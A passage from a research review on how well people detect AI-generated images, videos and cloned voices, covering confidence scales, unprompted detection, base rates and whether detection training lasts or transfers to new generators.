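Even so, the listeners' most common confidence rating for every clip was "very confident" or "somewhat confident". Sixteen of the 22 thought one synthetic voice calmly reading the bank script was human, and "very confident" was the most common rating for that clip. Many listeners said that pauses, breathing and words such as "um" showed that a speaker was human. These clues gave them a reason to feel sure but could not help them tell the voices apart, because the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the synthetic and the human voices.

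These listeners' overconfidence can't be calculated, because "somewhat confident" might mean 60% to one person and 85% to another. Nearly half of them chose "very confident" for at least five clips, but five is less than a third of the 16. The study shows that people can feel sure when they have no ability to tell, but with 22 listeners and four speakers, it can't show how common this is.

### Why the studies disagree

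The confidence scale may explain most of the disagreement about overprecision. Three of the studies asked people how sure they were after each item, but used different scales:

| Study | Scale | Average position between the ends of the scale | Certainty as the researchers read it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | 50% to 100% | 55% of the way up | 78% | 58% |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 to 7, read as 50% to 100% | 70% of the way up | 85% | 65% |
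| Xue and colleagues | 0% to 100% | 64% of the way up | 64% | 62% |

People rated their confidence a little above the middle of the scale in all three studies. This looks like strong overconfidence if the bottom of the scale means a 50% chance of being right, and like good calibration if it means 0%. But with two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% sure of the one they choose, since they could switch to the other. Some of Xue and colleagues' participants probably used 0% to mean "no idea". If their ratings ran from 50% to 100%, as Tan and colleagues assumed for their own scale, their average confidence would be 82%, about 19 points above their accuracy.

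The lower reading is right if people treated the scale as a true probability, and the higher one is right if they treated it as a gauge from clueless to certain. People probably differed in how they treated it. The scale that starts at 50% has its own bias, because someone who is purely guessing can only overstate their confidence. So people who feel about equally sure could produce both the finding that people are about 20 points too sure and the finding that they are not overprecise on average.

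Overconfidence also depends on how hard the test is. Xue and colleagues' participants were right about 68% of the real entertainment clips and 54% of the AI-generated environmental ones, such as wildfires and endangered animals. Their certainty was almost the same for both, at 62% and 63%, so they were six points underconfident about the first and nine points overconfident about the second. Köbis and colleagues chose videos that were hard for software, and their participants did worse than Xue and colleagues' did, which would raise their overconfidence even on an identical scale. Xue and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Davodi, Barrington and colleagues as evidence that accuracy depends on the length of the video.

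People also answer differently depending on when researchers ask. Before a test, they can only report a general belief about themselves, but afterwards they know whether the items felt difficult. Kim and Kim asked about confidence once, after the last portrait but before people saw their scores. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users, compared with about 0.13 for the estimates Xue and colleagues collected in advance. Timing may not be the only reason, since Kim and Kim's participants also varied more in ability. But listening to the scam calls did change people's confidence. Of the 22 listeners, 12 said it had fallen as they went along and five said it had risen.

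Recently watched videos can also lower people's confidence. In *seeing is not believing*, a 2026 experiment with 100 people, half first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated and the other half watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos, and those who had started with AI videos were less confident in their judgments.

Opinion polls are the weakest evidence, because they usually ask how confident people feel in general. According to The Nation (2026), a majority of Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident they could identify AI-generated images and videos, and people aged 18 to 34 overwhelmingly were. The poll also showed participants two stock headshots and two made by Google's Nano Banana 2.0, but four pictures are too few to tell whether any one person's confidence is justified.

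### Age, phones and familiarity with AI

Kim and Kim's test is the most detailed on age. Among phone users, accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points over 40 years. Among computer users, it fell by 0.23 points a year, or about nine points over the same span. Computer users also scored 3.65 points higher overall. Small screens may hide flaws, but participants chose their own device and few older people chose a computer, so the difference could partly reflect who used each device.

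Confidence also fell with age, and faster among women than among men. On phones, women in their sixties scored 16 points lower than men of the same age, though there was no overall difference between the sexes. Statistically, lower confidence accounts for about a sixth of the link between age and accuracy on phones. But people rated their confidence after 20 portraits, so those who struggled had good reason to report low confidence, and the result doesn't show that self-doubt makes people worse at the task.

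Xue and colleagues found that older participants were more overconfident on all three measures, because they scored lower without lowering their self-assessment to match. Kim and Kim found that confidence fell with age. Both findings can be true, because Kim and Kim's five-step scale, from "very not confident" to "very confident", can't show whether confidence fell as far as accuracy did. The samples also differed. Xue and colleagues used quotas to approximate the American population, while Kim and Kim's test spread through online communities in Korean and English.

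People who used generative AI more often, or rated their AI literacy higher, did better on Xue and colleagues' videos but overrated themselves more. The link between AI literacy and overrating comes partly from how literacy was measured. The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed, for example, that they could tell whether they were interacting with an AI or a human, so it measured their confidence in a closely related ability. Anyone inclined to rate themselves highly would score high on the questionnaire and also rate their performance on the videos highly.

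### Does overconfidence make people share more?

After each clip, Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 2.44. Answers were 0.33 higher on average for each standard deviation of overprecision (about 20 points), after adjusting for age, politics, use of AI and the other two forms of overconfidence. More frequent use of generative AI was more strongly linked to willingness to share, at 0.59 per standard deviation.

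Overestimation and overplacement were also associated with more sharing when analyzed separately, but those links disappeared when all three measures were analyzed together. The measures overlap heavily, partly because each compares a person's belief with that same person's score, so it is hard to say that overprecision in particular is the form of overconfidence that matters.

Greater overprecision went with more willingness to share clips that viewers believed a person had filmed, and less willingness to share clips they believed AI had made. The analysis accounted for both the viewer's answer and what the clip really was, which together determine whether the answer was right. The result therefore probably means that people were more willing to share a clip when they felt sure it was real, whether or not that certainty was justified.

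The finding is a correlation, and several things besides overconfidence could produce it. Participants rated their certainty and their willingness to share within moments of each other, so someone who habitually picks high numbers would score high on both. People who enjoy a clip might be more willing to share it and less inclined to question it. Asking where a clip came from just before asking about sharing also makes its origin seem more important than it would in an ordinary feed. Participants reported only what they thought they would do, and someone who shares an AI video may know it is AI-generated and say so.

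## What happens when people are not looking for fakes?

People voice suspicion about far fewer fakes when nobody has told them to look for any. Nearly all the scores so far come from people who knew that some items were fake and whose only job was to find them. The standard test differs from everyday viewing in at least eight ways, and they don't all bias the score in the same direction:

| Difference from everyday viewing | Probable effect on the test result |
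|---|---|
| The test adds a warning about fakes | People catch more fakes and reject more real items |
| It adds full attention to each item | People discern better than they would while browsing |
| It adds many fakes, usually half the set | People's "fake" verdicts are right more often |
| It adds unlimited time | People discern better, if they use the time |
| It removes the source | People discern worse, though perhaps only slightly |
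| It removes the caption | Either direction, because a caption can inform or mislead |
| It removes other people's comments | People discern worse, if the comments are usually right |
| It removes the chance to search | People discern worse, especially about public events |

Researchers have tested the first four differences much more thoroughly than the last four.

### Deepfakes that nobody mentioned

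Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British adults clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Everyone first watched a minute of an interview with him to learn how he looks and speaks. One group then watched five genuine clips, while a second group watched four of those clips and a deepfake made by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. Neither group heard anything about fakes beforehand. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake.

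With about 360 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true increase of up to about five points, but not a large one. The question was also vague. A third of the people who saw only genuine footage found something odd in it, and both groups most often named the second clip, which was real. The group that saw the deepfake named it next most often, so a few people probably noticed it.

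A third group read that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, then chose the clips they thought were fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else. The 45% who chose more than one clip counted as wrong, even if the deepfake was among their choices. Of those who chose a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. By the same arithmetic, 21.6% corresponds to judging each clip correctly about 74% of the time. True accuracy per clip is probably lower, because knowing that at least one clip was fake made the task easier.

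The 21.6% therefore can't be compared with the 32.9%, and the experiment doesn't show how much the warning improved detection. It does show a drawback, because 78.4% of the warned viewers called at least one genuine clip fake.

Groh and colleagues' five experiments on speeches by Biden and Trump, with 2,215 recruited participants, allow a closer comparison. In one experiment, 302 people said whether each video was fabricated. In another, 200 people were told only that MIT researchers wanted their thoughts on material they might see on social media. After each item they answered "What comes to mind?", and the researchers checked the answers for any suspicion of fakery. Both experiments included the same deepfakes with cloned voices. People who were asked directly caught 72% of them and wrongly called 14% of the matching real videos fabricated. People who were not asked voiced suspicion about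 32.4% of the deepfakes and 6% of the real videos.

These rates give a d' of about 1.7 for the people who were asked and 1.1 for those who weren't. The response criterion, which measures the tendency not to report a fake, rose from about +0.25 to +1.0, so the unprompted viewers needed much stronger evidence before they mentioned one. But someone may notice an odd mouth movement and write about the politics instead, so 32.4% is a minimum for the share of deepfakes people noticed.

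The unprompted experiment also covered sound recordings and written transcripts. The table compares its results with those of a third experiment, in which 1,006 people judged the same speeches after a direct question:

| Format | Accuracy when asked directly | Fakes that drew unprompted suspicion | Real items that drew unprompted suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound alone | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
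| Video with sound | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

The formats rank in the same order whether or not people are asked to look for fakes. Video with sound helps people most in telling real from fake, and the words alone help very little. Sound alone helps less than it did when the fakes used actors' voices, which listeners in the project's first experiment judged correctly 81% of the time. Unprompted listeners hardly ever mentioned fakery, which is worrying because victims of phone fraud have only the voice to judge by.

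Unprompted viewers do comment when a fake is blatant. Groh and colleagues included a clip in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 86.5% of the responses to it expressed suspicion. They also randomly varied whether people saw this clip first or last. Seeing it first raised suspicion of the fakes by 7.4 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and suspicion of real items by 6.3 points. Seeing the clip first made people more suspicious in general but hardly better at telling real items from fakes.

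*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. Warning people that this particular video was a deepfake made them more likely to think it was one, but a general warning that deepfakes exist did not. The fake confession influenced judgments of the person's guilt even among people who believed the specific warning. A detection score therefore doesn't measure how much a fake affects the people who see it.

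Hiding a study's purpose isn't enough to recreate casual viewing. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, didn't tell their 24 participants that the study was about deepfakes. After each silent clip, participants said only whether it showed a particular person, such as Barack Obama. They accepted 29.6% of the deepfakes and rejected 13.3% of the genuine clips, which gives a d' of about 1.6, better than in most tests where people know they are looking for fakes. But they answered the identity question 104 times, and half of the clips were deepfakes or showed look-alikes, so they had good reason to inspect faces closely. Afterwards, 75% said they had detected deepfakes during the experiment.

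### Watching a video and inspecting it

Casual viewers miss flaws partly because they look at something else. For *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 adults as they watched five-second videos of physics demonstrations, animals, food and sports. Half of the videos were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the other half from descriptions and still frames of real ones. Each person first watched 20 videos normally and described each in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 others and said whether each was AI-generated.

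When people watched AI-generated videos to detect AI, their eyes stopped in more places, for less time each, and jumped further between them than when they watched normally. In one AI-generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while the apparatus holding the stick changes and one stick becomes two. People watching normally looked mostly at the bursting balloon and then at its remains on the table. Those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the area where the stick doubled.

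Participants still made many mistakes when they inspected the videos, and were right 66.4% of the time. Their gaze hardly differed between real and AI-generated videos. It differed more with what they believed, as they looked at more points in the AI videos that they mistook for real ones. An experiment on faces by Bozkir and colleagues, described in the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, had a similar result. The task and whether people expected synthetic faces affected eye movements more consistently than whether the faces were synthetic.

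In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the detection task always came second, so people had already practised with the equipment and format and may have been tired. Either could change how they looked at the screen. The researchers also didn't measure how many fakes people noticed during normal viewing. The study supports the idea that people watch differently when they are looking for fakes, but not Shi and colleagues' broader suggestion that merely knowing videos can be fake changes how people watch.

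### Short clips, poor pictures, distraction and rare fakes

In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) still told participants to look for fakes but made the viewing conditions more like browsing. The 900 participants, 180 in each condition, judged silent clips of single faces. Half the clips were deepfakes in all but one condition. The researchers had removed the crudest deepfakes and those they couldn't tell from the originals.

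| Condition | Fakes recognised | Main change from the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 73.3% | |
| Clip disappears after two seconds | 65.3% | Lower d', more reluctance to answer "fake" |
| Blurred, heavily compressed clip | 65.5% | Lower d' |
| Counting odd digits while watching | 67.4% | Lower d' |
| One clip in five is fake | 54.8% | Much more reluctance to answer "fake" |

Every change lowered the hit rate. Blurring lowered d' the most, so it must have raised false alarms as well as misses. The time limit lowered the hit rate by only eight points, perhaps because people with unlimited time didn't use much of it. Their median response time in the standard test was 2.8 seconds.

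Making fakes rare lowered the hit rate the most but had no significant effect on d'. Participants learned the right answer after every clip, so they could discover that most clips were real and demand stronger evidence before answering "fake". If their d' stayed the same, their false alarm rate must have fallen from 28% to roughly 13%. Their accuracy would then have risen from about 73% to about 80%, even though they missed nearly half of the fakes.

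Groh and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In their experiment, 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches, of which either four or 16 were fake. People who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes than people who saw four. The number of fakes had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which combines these two opposite shifts. Participants therefore answered "fake" less readily when fakes were common, whereas Josephs and colleagues' participants did so when fakes were rare.

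Feedback probably explains the difference. Groh and colleagues didn't tell participants the share of fakes or any right answers until the end, and they showed only 20 speeches, compared with Josephs and colleagues' 100 clips, so participants had little chance to learn how common fakes were. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect most of what they see to be fake, so in the set with 16 fakes they accepted too many of them as real. The material also differed, since Josephs and colleagues used silent clips of unknown faces rather than speeches by two presidents.

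Everyday viewers seldom find out whether a video was fake, so Groh and colleagues' test is the more realistic one in that respect. But years of seeing mostly real videos probably make viewers reluctant to suspect a fake, as feedback did for Josephs and colleagues' participants. Neither experiment tested a rate of fakes below 20%. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news makes up less than 1% of the news people see, though they expect generative AI to raise the share of fabricated material.

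### Why most "fake" verdicts can be wrong

The share of fakes affects how often a "synthetic" verdict is right, even if it has no effect on how people answer. Tan and colleagues' participants recognised 65.4% of synthetic photographs and called 35.8% of real ones synthetic. With half the photographs synthetic, about 65% of their "synthetic" verdicts were right. If one photograph in twenty were synthetic, only 9% would be right. If one in a hundred were, people with the same rates who judged 10,000 photographs would correctly flag 65 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 3,544 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 1.8% of their "synthetic" verdicts would be right.

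This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. Here the cause is that an item is fake, and the effect is that a viewer calls it fake:

P(item is fake, given a "fake" verdict) = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that an item is fake by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. For Tan and colleagues' participants, that multiplier is 65.4/35.8, or about 1.8. If the base rate, the share of items that are fake, is one photograph in a hundred, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a "fake" verdict raises them only to about 1.8 to 99. Viewers who are guessing have a multiplier of 1, so their verdicts add no information.

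The next table applies the rule to these viewers and to the two groups who saw Groh and colleagues' deepfake videos:

| Viewers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | "Fake" verdicts that are right if half the items are fake | If one in ten is fake | If one in a hundred is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, asked directly | 65.4% | 35.8% | 65% | 17% | 1.8% |
| Speeches, asked directly | 72% | 14% | 84% | 36% | 5% |
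| Speeches, not asked | 32.4% | 6% | 84% | 38% | 5% |

Unprompted viewers of the speeches voiced suspicion less than half as often as those who were asked, but their suspicions were about equally reliable. They raised fewer false alarms and caught fewer fakes, by similar proportions. If one speech in a hundred were fake, about 95% of the suspicions in each group would be wrong.

These calculations assume that the hit and false alarm rates stay the same as fakes become rarer, but Josephs and colleagues found that people become more careful when they learn that fakes are rare. In their rare-fakes condition, participants caught about 54.8% of fakes and called about 13% of real items fake. If one item in a hundred were fake, about 4% of "fake" verdicts would be right at those rates, compared with under 3% at the rates in their standard test. The improvement is small because real items far outnumber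 fakes. At the same base rate, viewers who catch 65.4% of synthetic photographs would have to call fewer than one real photograph in 150 synthetic for half of their "synthetic" verdicts to be right.

The figure of one in a hundred is only an illustration. The share of fakes varies with the platform and the kind of material. Someone who follows AI art accounts sees many more synthetic pictures than someone who mostly sees family photographs. A viewer may also have a reason for suspicion, such as an unexpected request for money, which raises the odds that the material is fake before the viewer looks for any flaw.

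### What the missing context might add

Reasons for suspicion usually come from the context, which most tests remove. The source seems the most useful part of that context, since a viewer can check whether a clip came from a broadcaster or an anonymous account. Groh and colleagues cite research showing that Americans are generally good at distinguishing high-quality publishers from low-quality ones. They also cite studies in which making the source more prominent didn't change how accurately people identified fabricated stories or manipulated images, though the evidence on headlines is mixed. Removing the source may therefore lower scores less than one might expect.

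A caption that contradicts what viewers already know gives them a reason for doubt, but a forger can also write one that explains away the flaws. For the speeches, content alone revealed little, and people who read only the transcripts were right 57% or 58% of the time.

Viewers may also know the person shown. Arisoy and colleagues' participants accepted 32% of the deepfakes of famous people but 20% of the deepfakes of actors they had just seen for the first time. Arisoy and colleagues conclude that familiarity offered no protection. But participants also rejected 10% of the genuine clips of famous people, compared with 28% for the unfamiliar actors. Their d' was about 1.8 for the famous people and 1.4 for the actors, so they distinguished real from fake at least as well when they knew the face, and were more inclined to accept those clips as real.

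Other people's comments could help more. When Josephs and colleagues took the majority verdict on each video, it was right 84% of the time in the standard test and at least 80% of the time with rare fakes, short clips or distraction. Only blurring the videos lowered it much, to 72%. But those viewers judged independently, while people in a comment thread can read and copy one another. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied this kind of collaboration on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss whether media are real or AI-generated. As its title indicates, it argues that communities may for now be able to detect AI-generated media when individuals cannot.

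Context can also make detection harder. Bhatti and colleagues note that their recordings of scam openings lacked the back-and-forth of a real call, in which the scammer adapts to the victim and increases the pressure. Their listeners had nothing at stake, while a real victim may be frightened or worried about losing money.

### What a field study would need

A field study would have to find out how people react to fakes in their own feeds before anyone has asked them about fakes. Researchers would need to know which items were synthetic, either by placing their own or by working with a platform that has reliable records. They would also need comparable real items to measure false alarms. They could record whether people commented on each item, reported it, searched for its origin or shared it, and only afterwards ask what they had believed.

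Such a study would have to be large because fakes are rare. If one item in a hundred is fake and people notice about 30% of the fakes, researchers would need roughly 1,000 viewings of fakes to measure that rate to within three points, and so about 100,000 viewings in all. They would also need many different fakes. Placing convincing fakes in people's feeds without telling them raises ethical problems too. To reduce these problems, participants could agree in advance to a study of their browsing, see only harmless fakes and learn afterwards which items were synthetic.

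No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have met all these conditions. The Reddit study comes closest because it examined judgments people made without being asked, but the forum's members were already looking for fakes. Cooke and colleagues imitated the look of a news feed but asked people to classify every item.

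## Does training help, and does the benefit last and carry over?

Training usually makes people better at spotting new fakes of the kind they trained on, but some of the apparent benefit is greater suspicion, because trained people often call more real items fake too. It is less clear whether the benefit lasts. Researchers have barely tested whether it extends to generators left out of the training, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether it extends to other media or to everyday viewing.

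Both meta-analyses found that people were more accurate with help, scoring 65.14% in Diel and colleagues' analysis and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues', compared with about 56% without it. But Diel and colleagues' figure combines training with feedback, advice from AI detection software, and caricatures that exaggerate a fake's distortions. Only the training could teach people something they can use later without help.

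Results also vary widely between individual experiments. In one face study that Guo and colleagues list, written advice made no reliable difference. In another, a tutorial on flaws raised accuracy from 48% to 59%, and in a third, training with feedback raised it from 44% to 65%. The pooled gap of six to ten points also comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't measure how much a given person would gain.

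### Five tests of transfer

People who do well at the end of a training session may still not be able to use the skill elsewhere. There are five separate things to test:

| Test | What it asks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same generators | Do people do better on unseen fakes from generators that the training covered? | Passed for still pictures; written tips failed for video |
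| New generators | Do they do better on fakes from generators that the training left out? | Only partly run, with mixed results |
| Other media | Does training on pictures help with voices or video, or the reverse? | Never run |
| Later dates | Does the benefit survive for weeks or months? | Mixed |
| Ordinary viewing | Do people use the skill when nobody has asked them to look for fakes? | Never run |

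All five need items that people haven't already judged. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound, told them the right answer after each one, and then had them judge the same 40 again. The participants then did the same with 40 videos from a second collection.

When Hashmi and colleagues had participants judge the same videos a second time, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. Anyone who remembered all the answers would have scored 100%. Participants corrected about half of their earlier mistakes but also changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement may come from remembering particular videos, and that they didn't test whether people could spot fakes in new ones.

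### New items from the same generators

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-designed training experiments, in which an expert gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute presentation with 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones. The presentation covered five kinds of flaw: implausible bodies, an overly polished style, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. The real pictures had ordinary flaws, such as those from compression, to teach the analysts that a flaw alone doesn't show that a picture is fake.

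Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the presentation and 40 different ones afterwards. One group judged set A before training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. This design, known as counterbalancing, lets researchers compare trained and untrained people on the same pictures. If everyone had judged the sets in the same order, an easier second set would have looked like learning.

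Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mainly through a gain of 14.2 points on real photographs. But their regression table implies a smaller effect:

| Pictures | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 points |

Accuracy rose from 68% to 78% in one group and from 72% to 73% in the other, so training added about 5.5 points on average. The reported 9 points is the difference between those two gains. It can't measure the effect of training, because both groups were trained. The difference arose because set A was easier than set B, which favored the group that judged A second. The 14.2-point figure was calculated the same way. Within each set, accuracy was about 8 points higher after training than before on AI-generated pictures, and 3 points higher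 on real ones.

The researchers' signal detection analysis avoids this problem because it averages the two groups. Sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance. The criterion (c) moved by 0.12 towards "AI-generated", which could easily be chance. The training therefore improved the analysts' judgment without making them much more suspicious, but it helped them mostly with fakes. The paper's most striking result, a 40-point gain on portraits, comes from the same flawed calculation, so it probably reflects how the researchers divided the portraits between the sets.

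The experiment has other limits. No untrained group took the test twice, so practice may account for some of the gain. With only 32 analysts, results for subgroups of about ten people are very uncertain. The fakes in both the presentation and the test came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

Other training programs have made people more suspicious of real faces. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested 237 people online in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*. One kind of training pointed out visible flaws, and another showed how a generator makes a face. According to Kamali and colleagues' summary, these two kinds raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

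Training like this can raise d' while shifting c towards "fake". Suppose people initially call 50% of generated faces and 30% of real ones fake, and training changes the rates to 70% and 35%. Then d' rises from 0.5 to 0.9, about as much as it did for the analysts, but c moves 0.33 towards "fake", nearly three times as far as the analysts' did. If the actual starting rates were similar, the two programs improved skill by about the same amount, but Chen and colleagues' program increased suspicion more.

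Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found similarly mixed results after only five minutes of training. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then judged ten practice faces with feedback. Without training, people recruited online recognised 31% of the generated faces and super-recognisers 41%. Among newly recruited participants who had the training, people recruited online recognised 51% and super-recognisers 64%, according to ScienceAlert.

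The 51% hit rate should be compared with the false alarm rate, not with random chance, as ScienceAlert does. Kamali and colleagues note that this kind of training also lowered accuracy on real faces, so part of the 20-point gain came from people calling more faces fake. The rest came from getting better at telling real and generated faces apart, because training also helped in Gray and colleagues' second experiment. People there picked the generated face from a pair, so a tendency to answer "fake" couldn't help them.

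Chen and colleagues suspect that people became more suspicious because the training materials contained no real faces. This is plausible, since people who see only flawed fakes learn only reasons to answer "fake". The seven real pictures in the analysts' presentation may have helped prevent this, but nobody has compared the same training with and without real examples.

#### One guide for all generators, or one for each

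Guo and colleagues' study of faces from five generators shows more directly what makes training increase people's suspicion instead of their skill. The researchers examined 500 generated faces and listed the flaws typical of each generator. Skin in StyleGAN3 faces, for instance, often has small oval or diamond-shaped patterns visible only under magnification, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 tends to make skin too smooth and faces too perfect.

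They then made two kinds of training. The general training was a five-minute video about flaws from all five generators, followed by ten practice questions. The specific training was a one- to three-minute video about a single generator, followed by five questions. Each of the 524 participants received one kind of training and was tested on faces from one generator, with new pictures after the training.

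| Generator | Accuracy before and after general training | Accuracy before and after specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Scores on single images rose by an average of about 3 points with general training and 11.5 with specific training. Both kinds helped people recognise fakes, except that general training did not help with Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose fakes people already caught more than 90% of the time. But general training significantly lowered accuracy on real photographs for three of the five generators, while specific training did so for none.

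General training probably did this by teaching people to look for flaws that the generator they were tested on didn't produce. Mismatched earrings, for example, are common in StyleGAN faces but rarer in Stable Diffusion faces. Real photographs sometimes seem to have one of the listed flaws, so a longer list gives people more reasons to call them fake. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixture of flaws also overloaded people.

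The gains are less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of training. Participants with the same generator seem to have judged one fixed set of pictures before training and another after it, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could be mistaken for learning. The comparison avoids this problem because both training groups judged the same pictures. But direct statistical tests of the gains supported the advantage of specific training only for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5.

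#### Tips that people followed without benefit

Written tips have a weaker record, especially for video. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, gave a random subset of 391 people a list of detection tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth or too wrinkly. Everyone then judged 20 ten-second videos, knowing that half were deepfakes. Those given the tips were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

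The tips changed where people looked, but this didn't help them judge the videos. When asked how they had judged them, 16% of participants with tips mentioned skin in general, compared with 1% of those without. Only 6% mentioned body movement, compared with 25% of those without, and hardly any mentioned a gut feeling, compared with 10%. Holmes and colleagues question whether the tips are fit for purpose and suggest directing people to the edge of the face or to mismatches between face and body.

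A tip for spotting fakes can work only if the fakes have the flaw it describes and real items mostly don't. Advice to check hands is useless if the generator no longer makes malformed hands or if the forger discards the pictures that have them.

### New generators

None of the training studies above shows that people can apply what they learned to a generator that the training left out. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3 for both training and testing, and Guo and colleagues' general training covered all five of the generators they tested. Guo and colleagues could have tested this by training some participants on one generator and then showing them faces from another, but they didn't. The advantage of specific training gives reason to doubt that the benefit carries over, since it suggests that much of what people learn is about features particular to one generator.

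The nearest thing to a test comes from Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They compared five short lessons with no lesson:

- written tips about common flaws;
- the same tips with example pictures;
- a timed game in which people clicked on the flaw;
- ten practice images with feedback and no tips;
- a paragraph about how image generators work.

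The researchers made nearly all the example fakes with DALL-E 3. The test fakes came from a wider range of sources, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3, a nonprofit's collection and pictures that went viral. Each person judged ten fakes and five real photographs. After exclusions, the first experiment had 1,112 American participants and a repeat with the same images had 561. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis for the repeat beforehand.

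The table shows the lessons that improved detection of fakes in at least one experiment. The d' and c values are calculated from each group's average rates:

| Experiment and lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no lesson | 61% | 16% | 1.3 | +0.35 |
| First: written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.4 | +0.23 |
| First: tips with pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.5 | +0.09 |
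| Repeat: no lesson | 68% | 17% | 1.4 | +0.24 |
| Repeat: written tips | 80% | 22% | 1.6 | −0.04 |
| Repeat: tips with pictures | 81% | 17% | 1.8 | +0.04 |
| Repeat: game | 78% | 25% | 1.4 | −0.05 |

Tips with pictures raised the hit rate by about 13 points in both experiments, and d' rose too. In the repeat experiment, the game raised the hit rate by 9 points without raising d', so those players had only become more suspicious. Feedback without tips and the paragraph about generators didn't reliably change the hit rate in either experiment. The gain from tips with pictures suggests that some of what people learned from DALL-E 3 examples carried over to other generators' fakes, but some of the test fakes also came from DALL-E 3, and Geissler and colleagues don't report results by generator.

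The evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images. They treated any change smaller than five points as no change, but in the first experiment the result for tips with pictures was compatible with anything from a 1-point improvement on real images to a 9-point loss. The statistical tests were therefore inconclusive, and a clear result was very unlikely with only five real images per person.

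Hashmi and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence about unfamiliar material, though they designed it for another purpose. All participants judged one collection of videos and received the answers before starting a second collection, from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They were right 59.5% of the time on their first viewing of the second collection. Holmes and colleagues' participants who received no tips were right 61% of the time on other videos from the same source. Practice with feedback on at least 40 videos therefore seems not to have helped people judge a new collection, but this is only a hint because the two groups and their videos differed.

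Training that doesn't depend on spotting flaws might carry over better. In AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Amy Dawel says that training on flaws has had limited success, partly because fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious ones. She led researchers at the Australian National University who instead trained people to notice overall qualities in which AI faces differ from human ones. ANU reports that a second group, in another country, improved as much as the first.

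But overall qualities can also be specific to one generator. The AIhub article illustrates the study with StyleGAN3 faces. White faces from its predecessor, StyleGAN2, tend to look unusually average, while Firefly's faces look slightly distinctive. A viewer who had learned that AI faces look average would therefore look for the wrong thing in Firefly's.

### Other media

No study appears to have trained people on one medium and tested them on another. Ivory and colleagues found that people's scores on faces did little to predict their scores on voices, which suggests that training would not carry over easily, though the voice test was too short to settle the question. Much of the advice also has no equivalent in other media. For example, checking fingers, shadows and earrings does not help people recognize a cloned voice on the telephone.

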